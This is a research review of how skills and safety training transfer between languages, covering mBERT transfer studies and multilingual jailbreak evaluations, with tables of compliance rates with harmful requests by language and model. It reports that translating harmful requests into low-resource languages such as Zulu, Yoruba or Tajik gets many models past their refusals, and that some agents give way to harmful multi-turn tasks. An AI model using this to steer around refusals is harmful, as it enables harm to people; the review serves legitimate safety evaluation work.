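Most research on language distance and transfer uses ordinary tasks, such as labelling parts of speech or answering questions about a passage. Researchers train a model on a task in one language, test it in others, and check whether the skill transfers better to closer languages. These studies cover more languages than most safety tests do, and some directly compare linguistic distance with internal similarity.

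### Early results from multilingual BERT

Much of the older evidence comes from multilingual BERT (mBERT), a 12-layer *encoder*, a model that turns text into vectors for classification instead of writing a continuation. In *Identifying the Correlation Between Language Distance and Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Philippy, Guo and Haddadan (2023) trained a separate version of mBERT in each of 15 languages to judge how one sentence logically relates to another, then tested each version in the other 14 languages.

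Transfer was worse between more distant languages by all five URIEL distance measures. The rank correlation with accuracy was −0.47 for syntactic distance, −0.39 for genealogical, −0.32 for geographic, −0.27 for phonological and −0.13 for inventories of speech sounds.

Philippy, Guo and Haddadan also measured how much training changed the model's activations for each target language, using CKA to compare activations on the same sentences before and after training. Only genealogical distance correlated with this change at every layer. Languages whose activations changed more also tended to have higher accuracy, with a correlation of 0.71 at layer 11 but about zero at layer 5. This fits the idea that training transfers by changing processing that languages share. But researchers can't use the change to forecast transfer, because they can only measure it after training. In three pilot experiments,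 Philippy, Guo and Haddadan froze some early layers to try to alter the link between distance and transfer, but the correlations moved by only about 0.01.

### The best predictor depends on the task

One task in 15 languages is a narrow basis for a general rule. Blaschke, Fedzechkina and ter Hoeve (2025), in *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer*, covered 263 languages and three tasks: tagging parts of speech, parsing (working out which words in a sentence depend on which) and sorting sentences into seven topics. For each target language, they correlated the results from different source languages with each kind of similarity, then averaged the correlations across targets so that a language that is easy for every model couldn't distort the result. They also calculated similarities from the known lang2vec features instead of using URIEL's faulty ready-made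 distances.

| Task | What the classifier received | Best predictor | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Word vectors, partly from mBERT | Syntactic similarity | 0.57 |
| Tagging | Word vectors, partly from mBERT | Syntactic similarity | 0.37 |
| Topics | Counts of short letter sequences | Shared three-letter sequences | 0.65 |
| Topics | The same, after conversion to Latin letters | Similar basic vocabulary | 0.61 |
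| Topics | Sentence vectors from mBERT | Shared characters | 0.27 |

Most of these results make sense. Parsing depends on sentence structure, so it transfers better between languages with similar syntax. A classifier that uses only letter sequences can't transfer unless spellings overlap.

The last row is closest to how a language model works, and no kind of similarity predicted transfer well there. Transfer depended instead on whether the languages were in mBERT's pretraining data. Average accuracy was 68.3% if both languages were in the data, 46.5% if only the target was, 36.1% if only the source was and 33.2% if neither was. So for a task about meaning, pretraining on the target language mattered more than its similarity to the source.

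Ancestry can still be a good guide to choosing a source language. For parsing, choosing the syntactically closest source instead of the best possible one lowered the score by an average of 7 points, and choosing the closest relative lowered it by 8. Close relatives usually have similar syntax, though many unrelated languages do too.

Linguistic distance may also predict poorly because it combines hundreds of features into one number. In *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies*, Harmsen, Garst and colleagues (2026) tried to predict published measurements of how much pretraining in one language helps another, for 24 languages. Predictions from a single typological similarity score had a correlation of only 0.04 with the measurements. A statistical model that took 387 features as separate inputs reached 0.71.

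But a similar model that used only script, ancestry, region and Wikipedia size reached a correlation of 0.62, and the study was too small to show whether either model was better. The typological model's correlation also fell to 0.41 on pairs where the model had no data on either language. The model had probably learnt in part which languages transfer well in general, rather than which pairs transfer well.

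### Internal similarity and ancestry in a direct comparison

None of these studies tested whether similarity between languages inside the model predicts transfer. Idris and colleagues tested this in 816 training runs with three encoders built for African languages. The runs covered 12 languages from four families and three tasks: recognising names, tagging parts of speech and judging the sentiment of tweets.

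Across name recognition and tagging, the absolute correlation with transfer averaged 0.50 for the cosine gap and 0.44 for URIEL's genealogical distance. Which measure correlated more strongly depended on the model. The cosine gap did for name recognition with AfriBERTa (0.60 against 0.27), while genealogical distance did for tagging with AfroXLM-R (0.65 against 0.49). Idris and colleagues did not combine the two measures in one prediction, so these results don't show whether internal similarity adds any predictive power beyond ancestry.

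The choice of internal measure mattered more. Across all three tasks, the cosine gap and the retrieval measures averaged about 0.40, while CKA averaged 0.10. One possible reason is that CKA does not test for shared coordinates.

The cosine gap also helped in choosing a source language. For recognizing names with AfriBERTa, the language with the largest gap was the best source for half of the targets, compared with 9% for a random choice. With AfroXLM-R, it was the best source for only a quarter. No measure worked reliably for sentiment, but there were only 30 language pairs, and the measures were computed from formal text rather than tweets.

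### Examples in the prompt instead of training

CKA predicted transfer much better in the 2026 study by Philippy and colleagues, which involved no training. Each prompt contained four worked examples in a source language, followed by a question in the target language. The study covered six models of at most 4 billion parameters, 18 languages and seven tasks, including mathematics, general knowledge and topic classification. For each model and task, the researchers correlated performance with four kinds of lang2vec similarity (syntactic, genealogical, phonological and a combined measure) and with CKA between the two languages at the last layer.

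Linguistic similarity had no consistent relationship with performance. A few combinations of model and task had low or moderate correlations, but the great majority had no strong one. Correlations with CKA were much stronger, although their size varied between models and tasks. On their face, these results clearly favor internal similarity as the better predictor.

I would put less weight on it than that, for a reason to do with the outcome. 

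The study used the models' raw scores rather than their improvement over a prompt without examples. Those scores depend heavily on the target language and were highest in English. If well-resourced languages also have high CKA with one another, CKA will correlate with performance even where the examples don't help.

The study's comparison of source and target scores also illustrates the problem. Languages with high scores as targets had low scores as sources, with a correlation of −0.93, which Philippy and colleagues interpret as a real difference between the two roles. But they averaged each source language's scores over the other languages, so English's average as a source leaves out English itself, the easiest target. Even if the source language made no difference, English would have the lowest average for this reason alone, and the correlation would be exactly −1.

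Even if the CKA result is sound, it may not hold for training. Examples in a prompt mainly show a model what kind of answer to give and leave its weights unchanged, whereas training changes the weights. Philippy and colleagues suggest that linguistic similarity influences how the weights change but matters less when a model infers a task from examples, though they did not test this by training the same models.

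### Training current language models

Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025), in *Donors and Recipients*, did train some of the same models, including the small versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. They trained nine models on four multiple-choice tests in 11 languages, with each run using one test in one language. Training in one language raised scores on the same test in other languages by an average of 1.25 points, about 62% of the gain in the training language.

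Here linguistic distance did matter. The rank correlation with the gain was −0.61 for syntactic distance and −0.21 for phonological distance. The results may differ from those of the prompting study because this study used training instead of prompting, or because it measured gains instead of final scores.

The target language mattered more than the source. On Global-MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the target accounted for 52% of the variance in gains and the source for 14%. (Across all four tests, the target's share was 75%, but that probably includes differences between the tests.) Scores rose by an average of 2.13 points in Spanish but only 0.60 in Bengali. Part of the correlation with syntactic distance may therefore exist because Spanish is close to many of the other languages in the study and Bengali is not.

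Language ancestry did not reliably predict transfer between individual pairs. Bengali gained more from training in English (0.91 points) than from training in its relative Hindi (0.67), yet Bengali was the best source language for Hindi (1.09).

Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026) directly tested the effect of relatedness in *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*. They trained seven models, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on 4,800 reading-comprehension questions in Arabic dialects. They then tested the models in three other Semitic languages (Hebrew, Amharic and Maltese) and three languages unrelated to Arabic (Japanese, Korean and French).

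The Semitic languages gained an average of 10.9 points, compared with 6.5 for the unrelated languages, but they also started with much lower accuracy. After adjusting for starting accuracy, they gained 8.2 points less than the unrelated languages. Sharing a type of script with Arabic, as Hebrew does, made little difference.

Only two of the models, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B, improved by more than 2.3 points on average, so they provide most of the evidence. Their results give these shares of headroom closed:

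| Language | Related to Arabic? | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | Yes | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Maltese | Yes | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Amharic | Yes | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Japanese | No | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Korean | No | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| French | No | 0.79 | 0.39 |

Amharic, which has the fewest resources of the six, stands out in both models. Without it, the Semitic average is slightly below the unrelated average in the larger model and above it in the smaller one. Relatedness therefore shows no consistent benefit, but its apparent disadvantage probably has more to do with the models' weak Amharic. With only 100 questions per language, the test could also have missed a modest benefit.

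Haj Ahmed and colleagues argue that the training mostly taught the models to answer in the required format. When the untrained models were allowed to write out their reasoning before answering, the two GPT-OSS models improved by 41.0 and 22.8 points, more than the 33.5 and 22.0 points they gained from training. The models could evidently already understand much of the text. Every test prompt also contained instructions in Arabic, even when the passage was in French, so learning to follow those instructions could have helped in all six languages.

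### Similar grammar, similar activations

Relatedness may matter more for grammar itself. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) studied how four models handle three constructions, using 15 languages in total. One was subject-verb agreement, where a model should predict "is" after "The man near the cabinet" and "are" after "The men near the cabinet".

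For each language, they searched for a single direction in the activations that controls this choice. If $b$ is the activation vector for the first sentence, $s$ the vector for the second and $a$ a direction of length 1, the intervention replaces $b$ with

$$b' = b + \big((s-b)\cdot a\big)\,a$$

This copies the second sentence's value along $a$ into the first sentence and changes nothing else. If $a$ carries grammatical number, the model should switch from "is" to "are". Boguraev and colleagues then used the direction found in one language to intervene on sentences in another. This tests whether the languages share coordinates, which CKA does not.

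The directions worked across languages far better than in control tests, and they worked better between languages with similar syntax. Typological distance significantly predicted transfer at all nine sentence positions tested. Language family explained little, since the languages did not group cleanly by ancestry.

The amount of training data also seemed to matter little, but the evidence for this is weaker. It comes from one model and 7 to 13 languages per construction, and the correlations with the amount of data were fairly high (0.63 and 0.77) for one of the three constructions, gender agreement in pronouns. Languages with similar syntax also shared more tokens and more words of common origin, so the study can't isolate the effect of syntax.

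Typological distance and internal similarity are therefore correlated, even between models trained on different languages. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* compared models trained on one language each and found a correlation of −0.64 between URIEL's syntactic distance and CKA over 36 language pairs. If similar grammar helps transfer by making activations more similar, controlling for internal similarity could make typology look irrelevant even though it is one of the causes.

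A correlation between internal similarity and transfer does not mean that one causes the other. *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) describes encoders trained to represent different languages more similarly. The representations did become more similar, but classification in the target languages did not reliably improve.

### What to expect for safety training

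Safety training resembles the Arabic experiment more than it resembles parsing. It mostly teaches a model how to respond to requests it can already understand, and whether a request is harmful depends on its meaning, not its word order. Common ancestry and similar syntax should therefore help less than they do with grammar, while the model's competence in the target language should matter a lot. Internal similarity is a plausible predictor, but its correlation with transfer was only moderate, about 0.5, in the best direct comparison, and common ancestry predicted transfer almost as well. The cosine gap or a retrieval measure looks safer than CKA when the weights change.

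Refusal could still transfer differently from these tasks. A model that always picks the same option scores only about 25% on a four-option reading test, but a model that refuses everything scores 100% on harmful requests. English safety training could therefore seem to transfer to Thai just by making a model more likely to refuse unfamiliar text, even if the model's internal representations of the two languages had little in common.

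Refusal is also closer to all-or-nothing, because a model that has begun to comply often continues. Several languages might differ in their internal similarity to English but all be similar enough for the model to refuse nearly every harmful request, while in languages just below that level it often fails to refuse. Similarity would then separate the safe languages from the unsafe ones but would not rank the languages within either group.

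A refusal is free text, whereas most of the tasks above require a label or a choice between fixed options. Philippy and colleagues ran one experiment on free text, which tested whether models replied in the language the user wanted. Neither linguistic nor internal similarity predicted the results well, with every correlation below 0.3.

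## Which languages are protected less, and do related languages fare alike?

Researchers have sent the same harmful requests to finished models in dozens of languages and compared the compliance rates. Related languages mostly don't have similar rates, as they should if refusal transferred the way grammar does. The amount of text in a language predicts its compliance rate better than its ancestry does, although there are clear exceptions, and the best recent models show much smaller gaps between languages.

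### The first tests, in 2023

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, showed how uneven GPT-4's refusals were. (To jailbreak a model is to get it to answer requests that its training taught it to refuse.) They machine-translated 520 harmful requests into twelve languages and labelled the replies by hand:

| Language | Complied (%) | Refused (%) | Unclear (%) |
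|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53.1 | 17.1 | 29.8 |
| Scottish Gaelic | 43.1 | 45.2 | 11.7 |
| Hmong | 28.9 | 4.6 | 66.5 |
| Guarani | 16.0 | 18.3 | 65.8 |
| Bengali | 13.3 | 80.8 | 6.0 |
| Thai | 10.4 | 86.0 | 3.7 |
| Hebrew | 7.1 | 91.9 | 1.0 |
| Hindi | 6.5 | 91.9 | 1.5 |
| Arabic | 3.7 | 93.9 | 2.5 |
| Chinese | 2.7 | 96.0 | 1.4 |
| Ukrainian | 2.3 | 96.0 | 1.7 |
| English | 1.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 |
| Italian | 0.6 | 99.2 | 0.2 |

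The paper's best-known figure, 79% for low-resource languages, is higher than any row in the table because it combines four languages. It is the share of requests that GPT-4 complied with in at least one of Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani. The same calculation for four high-resource languages gives 11%.

GPT-4's compliance rates in Hmong and Guarani are moderate only because it often replied with nonsense, or merely identified the language and translated the request. Among the replies that clearly complied or refused, 86% complied in Hmong, compared with 76% in Zulu. The moderate rate in Hmong therefore reflects GPT-4's low competence in the language rather than frequent refusals.

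Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, first tested 15 requests in 30 languages. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to about 11% of them in high-resource languages and 55% in low-resource ones. They then had native speakers translate 315 requests into nine languages. On this larger test, ChatGPT's average rate of unsafe answers was 4.3% in high-resource languages, 11.3% in medium-resource and 14.9% in low-resource. GPT-4's rates were 3.6%, 4.1% and 10.2%. Both models stayed below 1% in English.

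These averages make the gradient look steadier than it was. ChatGPT's rate in Bengali was 28.3%, so the other two low-resource languages, Swahili and Javanese, must have averaged about 8.3%, which is below the medium-resource average. Bengali's label also depended on how resources were measured. Deng and colleagues called it low-resource based on its share of Common Crawl, while Yong and colleagues called it medium-resource based on the classes from 0 to 5.

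### Recent models

The large developers have since closed most of this gap for plain harmful requests. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) sent the same 520 requests to newer models. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to less than 1% of them in all ten languages, including Bengali, where the 2023 version of GPT-4 had complied with 13%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 stayed below 2%. Some open models perform equally well, including GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-27B in the 60-language test by Neuwinger and colleagues.

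Older and smaller open models did much worse. Atil and colleagues also used a harder set of 200 requests, which gave these rates of unsafe answers (%):

| Language | GPT-4o | Sonnet 4 | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.0 | 6.0 | 11.5 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 13.5 |
| Spanish | 4.0 | 4.0 | 16.0 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 4.0 |
| German | 3.0 | 2.5 | 17.0 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 14.0 |
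| Chinese | 5.5 | 4.0 | 12.0 | 3.5 | 15.0 | 12.5 |
| Arabic | 5.5 | 2.0 | 15.5 | 7.5 | 19.0 | 13.5 |
| Turkish | 6.0 | 5.0 | 26.5 | 12.5 | 46.5 | 28.0 |
| Korean | 5.0 | 2.0 | 20.0 | 6.5 | 42.5 | 24.0 |
| Bengali | 8.0 | 1.5 | 44.5 | 15.5 | 54.0 | 38.0 |
| Swahili | 5.5 | 6.0 | 17.0 | 39.5 | 45.0 | 33.0 |
| Telugu | 4.0 | 2.5 | 47.5 | 35.5 | 50.0 | 49.5 |

The least protected languages differ between models. Sonnet 4 gave more unsafe answers in English than in Bengali, while Llama-3.1-8B gave nine times as many in Bengali as in English. Linguistic distance is the same for every model, so it can't explain such differences on its own, but internal similarity could.

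Atil and colleagues also found that models gave fewer unsafe answers in languages where they scored higher on tests of general ability (rank correlation −0.70). This fits with competence in a language being important for ordinary skills. But the correlation pools results from six models, so it partly reflects the more capable models being safer in every language.

There is less evidence on African languages, for which Lemofouet and colleagues found fewer safety benchmarks than for other regions. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers seven of them, with translations that native speakers corrected. It classifies replies as compliance, refusal or deflection, which means missing the point of the request. Across 16 models, the average refusal rate fell from 78.1% in English to 62.7% in African languages. Deflection accounted for most of the difference, rising from 6.1% to 20.1%,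 while compliance rose only from 15.8% to 17.2%.

The gaps still vary widely between recent models. On 100 directly translated requests, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 complied with 1% in English and an average of 2.9% in the African languages. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rates were 2% and 4.4%. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 also complied with 2% in English, but with 32% in the African languages.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by AI institutes and government offices from eight countries and the European Union. The institutes and offices tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages, and human annotators made the final judgment on each reply. The share of replies that were both safe and relevant was within about 10–15% of the English result in every language, but it was slightly lower than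 in English for most of them, including well-resourced ones such as Chinese and Japanese.

The model could matter more than the language. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in Swahili. The joint test used one run per language and few annotators, so its small differences between languages may not be reliable.

### Does ancestry explain the rates?

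Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, give compliance rates for 14 languages on three open models. They machine-translated 572 harmful requests into each language, translated the replies back into English and used a classifier to decide whether the model had refused. The rates (%) were:

| Language | Family | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
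|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Indo-European | 1.9 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| French | Indo-European | 2.3 | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Spanish | Indo-European | 2.4 | 8.7 | 2.6 |
| Italian | Indo-European | 2.6 | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| Dutch | Indo-European | 3.0 | 16.1 | 1.7 |
| German | Indo-European | 3.5 | 13.5 | 1.4 |
| Russian | Indo-European | 3.8 | 9.6 | 2.6 |
| Polish | Indo-European | 9.1 | 12.4 | 2.4 |
| Arabic | Afro-Asiatic | 6.1 | 16.3 | 3.8 |
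| Thai | Kra–Dai | 10.0 | 21.0 | 4.5 |
| Chinese | Sino-Tibetan | 11.9 | 14.9 | 3.1 |
| Japanese | Japonic | 25.0 | 22.2 | 5.4 |
| Korean | Koreanic | 29.2 | 23.4 | 7.9 |
| Yoruba | Niger–Congo | 82.9 | 74.0 | 56.6 |

Ancestry seems to predict the rates well. On Gemma, the eight Indo-European languages all have rates of 2.6% or less, and the other six all have rates of 3.1% or more. The two groups are separated nearly as clearly on Llama and Qwen. But all eight are major European languages with plenty of text online, so resource level would predict much the same split.

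To separate the two explanations, we need Indo-European languages with little text. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) tested two of them, Belarusian and Tajik, along with Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. The study used the same requests and classifier as Wang and colleagues but a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B.

| Language | Family | Script | Resource class | Compliance rate (%) |
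|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Indo-European | Latin | 5 | 4.9 |
| Belarusian | Indo-European | Cyrillic | 3 | 24.7 |
| Yoruba | Niger–Congo | Latin | 2 | 61.5 |
| Bashkir | Turkic | Cyrillic | 1 | 87.9 |
| Tajik | Indo-European | Cyrillic | 1 | 92.0 |

The Indo-European languages now include both the lowest and highest rates. The rates follow the resource classes exactly, but five languages on one model are weak evidence. Comparing each language with a close relative is more informative.

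Belarusian and Russian are closely related and both use Cyrillic, but Russian has far more text. Wang and colleagues found a rate of 9.6% for Russian on Qwen2.5-7B, the same as for English. The 14-billion-parameter model had lower rates than the smaller one in both English and Yoruba, so its Russian rate is probably below 10% too. Its Belarusian rate is five times its English rate. Since the two languages barely differ in family or script, the obvious explanation is the difference in how much text they have.

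Being related to Russian may still help Belarusian somewhat. Thai, which is also in class 3, had a similar rate on the smaller Qwen model (21.0%), though it is unrelated to any of these languages and has its own script. Thai almost certainly has more text online than Belarusian, so Belarusian might have done worse if it were not related to Russian.

Tajik and Persian speakers can largely understand each other, but Tajik uses Cyrillic and Persian uses the Arabic script. In the joint institute test, Persian was within about 10–15% of English on both models. On Qwen2.5-14B, the gap between Tajik and English was 87 points. The models and measures differ, but hardly enough to explain a gap that large. Close ancestry clearly doesn't predict similar safety here, while script and resource level both remain possible explanations. The models refuse well in Russian, so Cyrillic itself is not the problem.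 But it keeps Tajik words from sharing tokens with their Persian equivalents, which may prevent a model from applying much of what it knows about Persian. Testing the same Tajik sentences in both scripts would show how much this matters.

**Bashkir and Turkish.** Atil and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-14B gave unsafe answers to 12.5% of the harder requests in Turkish and 1.9% of the easier ones. Ivanova found that the same model complied with 87.9% of requests in Bashkir. Again, the two related languages differ in script and resources. Ivanova also counted every reply except a refusal as compliance, while Atil and colleagues excluded nonsensical replies from the unsafe rate.

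Swahili, Xhosa and Chichewa offer the cleanest comparison, because all three are Bantu languages in the Latin script and Akinode and colleagues tested them with the same 100 requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with 11% of the requests in Swahili, 33% in Xhosa and 47% in Chichewa. Swahili has the most resources of the three, and Chichewa is in the lowest resource group. Swahili also had the lowest compliance rate on seven of the eight models with results for all three languages, though on several models the differences were only a few requests.

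Scottish Gaelic, like English, is Indo-European and uses the Latin script, yet GPT-4 complied with 43% of the requests in it in 2023. It complied with 2.7% of those in Chinese, which shares neither family nor script with English. Only resource level correctly predicts which of the two languages is protected less.

*LSR* (Faruna, 2026) adds weaker evidence that closely related languages can fare differently. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. Igala is one of Yoruba's closest relatives, but of the four African languages, Yoruba had the highest refusal rate and Igala the lowest, with unrelated Hausa in between. However, the test used only 14 requests per language, so the gap between Yoruba and Igala amounts to about three replies. The English requests were also more direct than the others, and the classifier looked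 for English refusal phrases, so it could have counted a refusal in Yoruba as compliance.

### Exceptions to the resource gradient

Resource level is a poor predictor of how well some languages are protected. Japanese (class 5) has more resources than Thai (class 3), but Llama-3.1-8B complied with 25.0% of harmful requests in Japanese and 10.0% in Thai. It complied even more often in Korean (class 4) than in Japanese.

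One possible reason is that Meta's list of officially supported languages for Llama 3.1 includes Thai but not Japanese or Korean. But it also omits Russian and Dutch, whose rates were below 4%. Grammar may also play a part. Japanese, Korean and Turkish all put the verb last and build words by adding suffixes. On the same model, Atil and colleagues found high rates for Korean (42.5%) and Turkish (46.5%), compared with 15.0% for Chinese and 19.0% for Arabic. So typological distance may matter in addition to resource level on Llama, but on Qwen2.5-14B the Korean rate was slightly below the Arabic one.

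A language's script can have its own effect, mainly on how well models understand requests. Amharic and Hausa are both Afro-Asiatic and have similar resource levels, but Amharic has its own script, which models split into many more tokens. On 343 requests written for African settings, GPT-5.2 deflected 31% in Amharic and 8% in Hausa. Its compliance rates were much closer, at 12% in Amharic and 10% in Hausa.

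### The argument for linguistic distance

Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation?*, argue that safety weakens as languages get further from English. They translated 280 requests into five Indian languages, corrected the translations by hand and tested GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-32B. The average rates were:

| Language | Branch or family | Harmful replies (%) | Refusals (%) |
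|---|---|---|---|
| English | Germanic | 4.7 | 39.3 |
| Hindi | Indo-Aryan | 6.1 | 43.8 |
| Assamese | Indo-Aryan | 10.2 | 29.9 |
| Marathi | Indo-Aryan | 10.4 | 40.7 |
| Kannada | Dravidian | 21.1 | 21.4 |
| Gujarati | Indo-Aryan | 22.0 | 22.0 |

These figures don't support the argument. Gujarati is closely related to Hindi and, like Hindi, distantly related to English, but its results are almost identical to those of Kannada, which is related to neither. The amount of text available in each language fits the results better, since Hindi has by far the most of the five Indian languages. Script might also matter, because the two languages with the most refusals, Hindi and Marathi, both use Devanagari.

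In Shukla and colleagues' test, refusal rates for Hindi and Marathi were no lower than for English. They conclude that refusals collapse by more than half in Indian languages, but they base this on a comparison with rates above 80% for French, Spanish and German, which come from another paper with a different set-up. They call the comparison only indicative. It is weak evidence, because the refusal rate for English was 82.7% in the other paper and 39.3% in their own test, a 43-point difference that the change of set-up alone accounts for.

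About half of the replies in Hindi and more than half in Gujarati and Kannada were neither refusals nor harmful answers. Many of these were evasive or off-topic, so poor comprehension may again explain part of the apparent safety gap.

*IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) covers more of the region, with twelve South Asian languages and twelve models. Its main measure ranged only from 0.72 to 0.84 across languages, although they included both Indo-Aryan and Dravidian ones. The average fell from 0.76 in native scripts to 0.42 when the same text was in Latin letters.

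Lemofouet and colleagues cite this study as evidence that safety declines with resource level, but it provides little evidence about refusal of harmful requests. Most of the prompts asked for harmless tasks under instructions meant to pressure the model, and the main measure counted agreeing to do the task as a failure. The part of the study that let models answer freely included only five clearly harmful requests per language.

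### Language made little difference for agents

An agent is a model that carries out tasks with software tools instead of just answering questions. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would help with harmful tasks over several turns of conversation, in English and six other languages. The researchers based the test on 44 tasks and ran it in full on GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-Next.

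Thirteen of the 18 pairings of model and language showed no statistically clear difference from English in how readily the agent gave way. Gemini 3 Flash gave way more readily in French, Ukrainian and Urdu, while Qwen3-Next gave way less readily in Hindi and Telugu. GPT-5.1 showed no clear difference in any language. Resource level can't explain this pattern, since French has far more text than Telugu.

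Lower competence in other languages partly explains the Qwen result, because the model often used its tools incorrectly and so failed to finish the harmful task. On harmless tasks, however, all three models did about equally well in every language, with average scores between 69.6 and 79.2 out of 100. Telugu scores were between 73.9 and 77.3. This suggests the gaps found in chat tests may largely disappear when a model is equally capable in each language. The study doesn't settle the question, because it left out languages like Yoruba and Tajik, where the chat gaps are largest.

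### Why these gaps do not measure transfer

All these tests examined only finished models, so there is no starting rate from which to calculate the share of headroom closed.

Even as measures of the finished model, the rates of unsafe answers vary widely between studies. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a test of Llama-3.1-8B with 75 harmful requests. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 out of 375 in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog combined. The Bengali rate was 10.7%, but Atil and colleagues found 54.0% for the same model with requests from the same benchmark. The Yoruba rate was at most 10.7%, while Wang and colleagues reported 82.9%. The tests used different selections of requests, translation methods and judges, and those choices evidently changed the rates more than most differences between languages do.

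Translation can raise or lower the rate. A mistranslated request may sound harmless, so the model answers it, or make no sense, so the model gives a useless reply. The risk is greatest in the languages most relevant to this question. Ivanova, who is not a native speaker of Belarusian, Tajik or Bashkir, checked the translations using Russian, Turkish and Persian, and was least confident about Bashkir. Vij and colleagues warn that even accurate translations can sound unnatural, for example when they keep English names.

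Adapting requests to a local setting creates a different problem, because it changes their content as well as their language. When Akinode and colleagues adapted their 100 requests to African contexts, GPT-4o's compliance rate in English rose from 3% to 23%. Researchers who compared direct requests in English with locally adapted ones in Yoruba would wrongly attribute such an increase to Yoruba.

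Poor comprehension raises the measured rate in studies that count confused replies as compliance, such as Ivanova's, and lowers it in studies that don't, such as that of Atil and colleagues. In Ivanova's Belarusian test, 24.7% of the replies were not refusals, but only about 16% were harmful. The 92.0% for Tajik may also include many useless replies.

Automatic judges also make more mistakes in some languages than in others. Akinode and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's labels matched those of native speakers on 80% of replies in Swahili, 61% in Yoruba and 57% in Amharic. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in its brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that in the joint institute test, the automatic judge's labels differed most from humans' labels in Japanese and Telugu. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological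 and nuclear.) Automatic judges can therefore be unreliable even in a high-resource language such as Japanese.

The Forum also points out that a failure outside English could come from the model or from separate filters that companies put around it. A company's filter might catch a harmful answer in French and miss the same answer in Yoruba, even if the model behaved the same way in both. This affects tests of commercial products more than tests of open models that researchers run themselves.

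Developers rarely disclose which languages their safety training covered, and better measurement would not solve that problem. According to the Forum, such training is rare outside English and, where it exists, is limited to a handful of high-resource languages. Training directly in a language can reduce unsafe answers without any transfer from English. When Deng and colleagues trained ChatGPT on safety examples in several languages, its average unsafe rate on ordinary harmful requests fell by 6.24 points. If developers add safety examples mainly in French, Spanish and German, models will have low rates of compliance with harmful requests in those languages, which are also close to English in ancestry, grammar and probably activations. Closeness to English would then correlate with safety even if no safety training had transferred.

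## How far does safety training in one language reach, and does similarity predict it?

In a few experiments, researchers chose the language of safety training and tested the same model before and after. Training in English often had large effects in other languages. These results are only weak evidence that internal similarity predicts transfer, because the languages most similar to English inside these models also tend to be the ones with the most training text.

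### English detoxification in 17 languages

The best-known experiment is about toxicity and uses models that are now old. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, applied DPO to six pretrained models. Their training data consisted of 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic continuation to avoid and a non-toxic one to prefer. They then gave the models about 1,000 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, in each of 17 languages, and sampled 25 short continuations per prompt. An automatic scorer rated every continuation. The table shows the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 was toxic, averaged over the languages:

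| Model | Before (%) | After (%) | Share of headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3B) | 46.8 | 3.9 | 0.92 |
| BLOOM (1.7B) | 45.6 | 6.3 | 0.86 |
| BLOOM (7.1B) | 49.2 | 14.5 | 0.71 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 55.5 | 21.4 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 64.2 | 20.1 | 0.69 |
| Aya-23 (8B) | 56.8 | 23.2 | 0.59 |

These are large effects for training that contained no text in the other languages. The larger models improved less, probably because of how they were trained rather than their size. Li and colleagues updated all the weights of the two smallest models, but in the others they trained only a small set of added weights, under 2% of the total. When they trained only added weights in BLOOM-1.7B, it also stayed more toxic.

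### Neurons that several languages share

Li and colleagues examined the internals of mGPT to find out why English training had changed its output in Hindi and Korean. The model has 196,608 neurons of the kind they studied. Each one responds to a certain pattern in the activations by adding a fixed vector to them, which makes some tokens more likely to come next.

To find the neurons behind toxic text, the researchers trained a probe to recognise toxic English comments and picked the 100 neurons whose output vectors pointed most nearly in the probe's direction. Of these, 36 were active when mGPT continued toxic English prompts. The output vectors of some of these neurons made related words more likely in several languages at once. One did this for words about propaganda and corruption in English, German and Russian.

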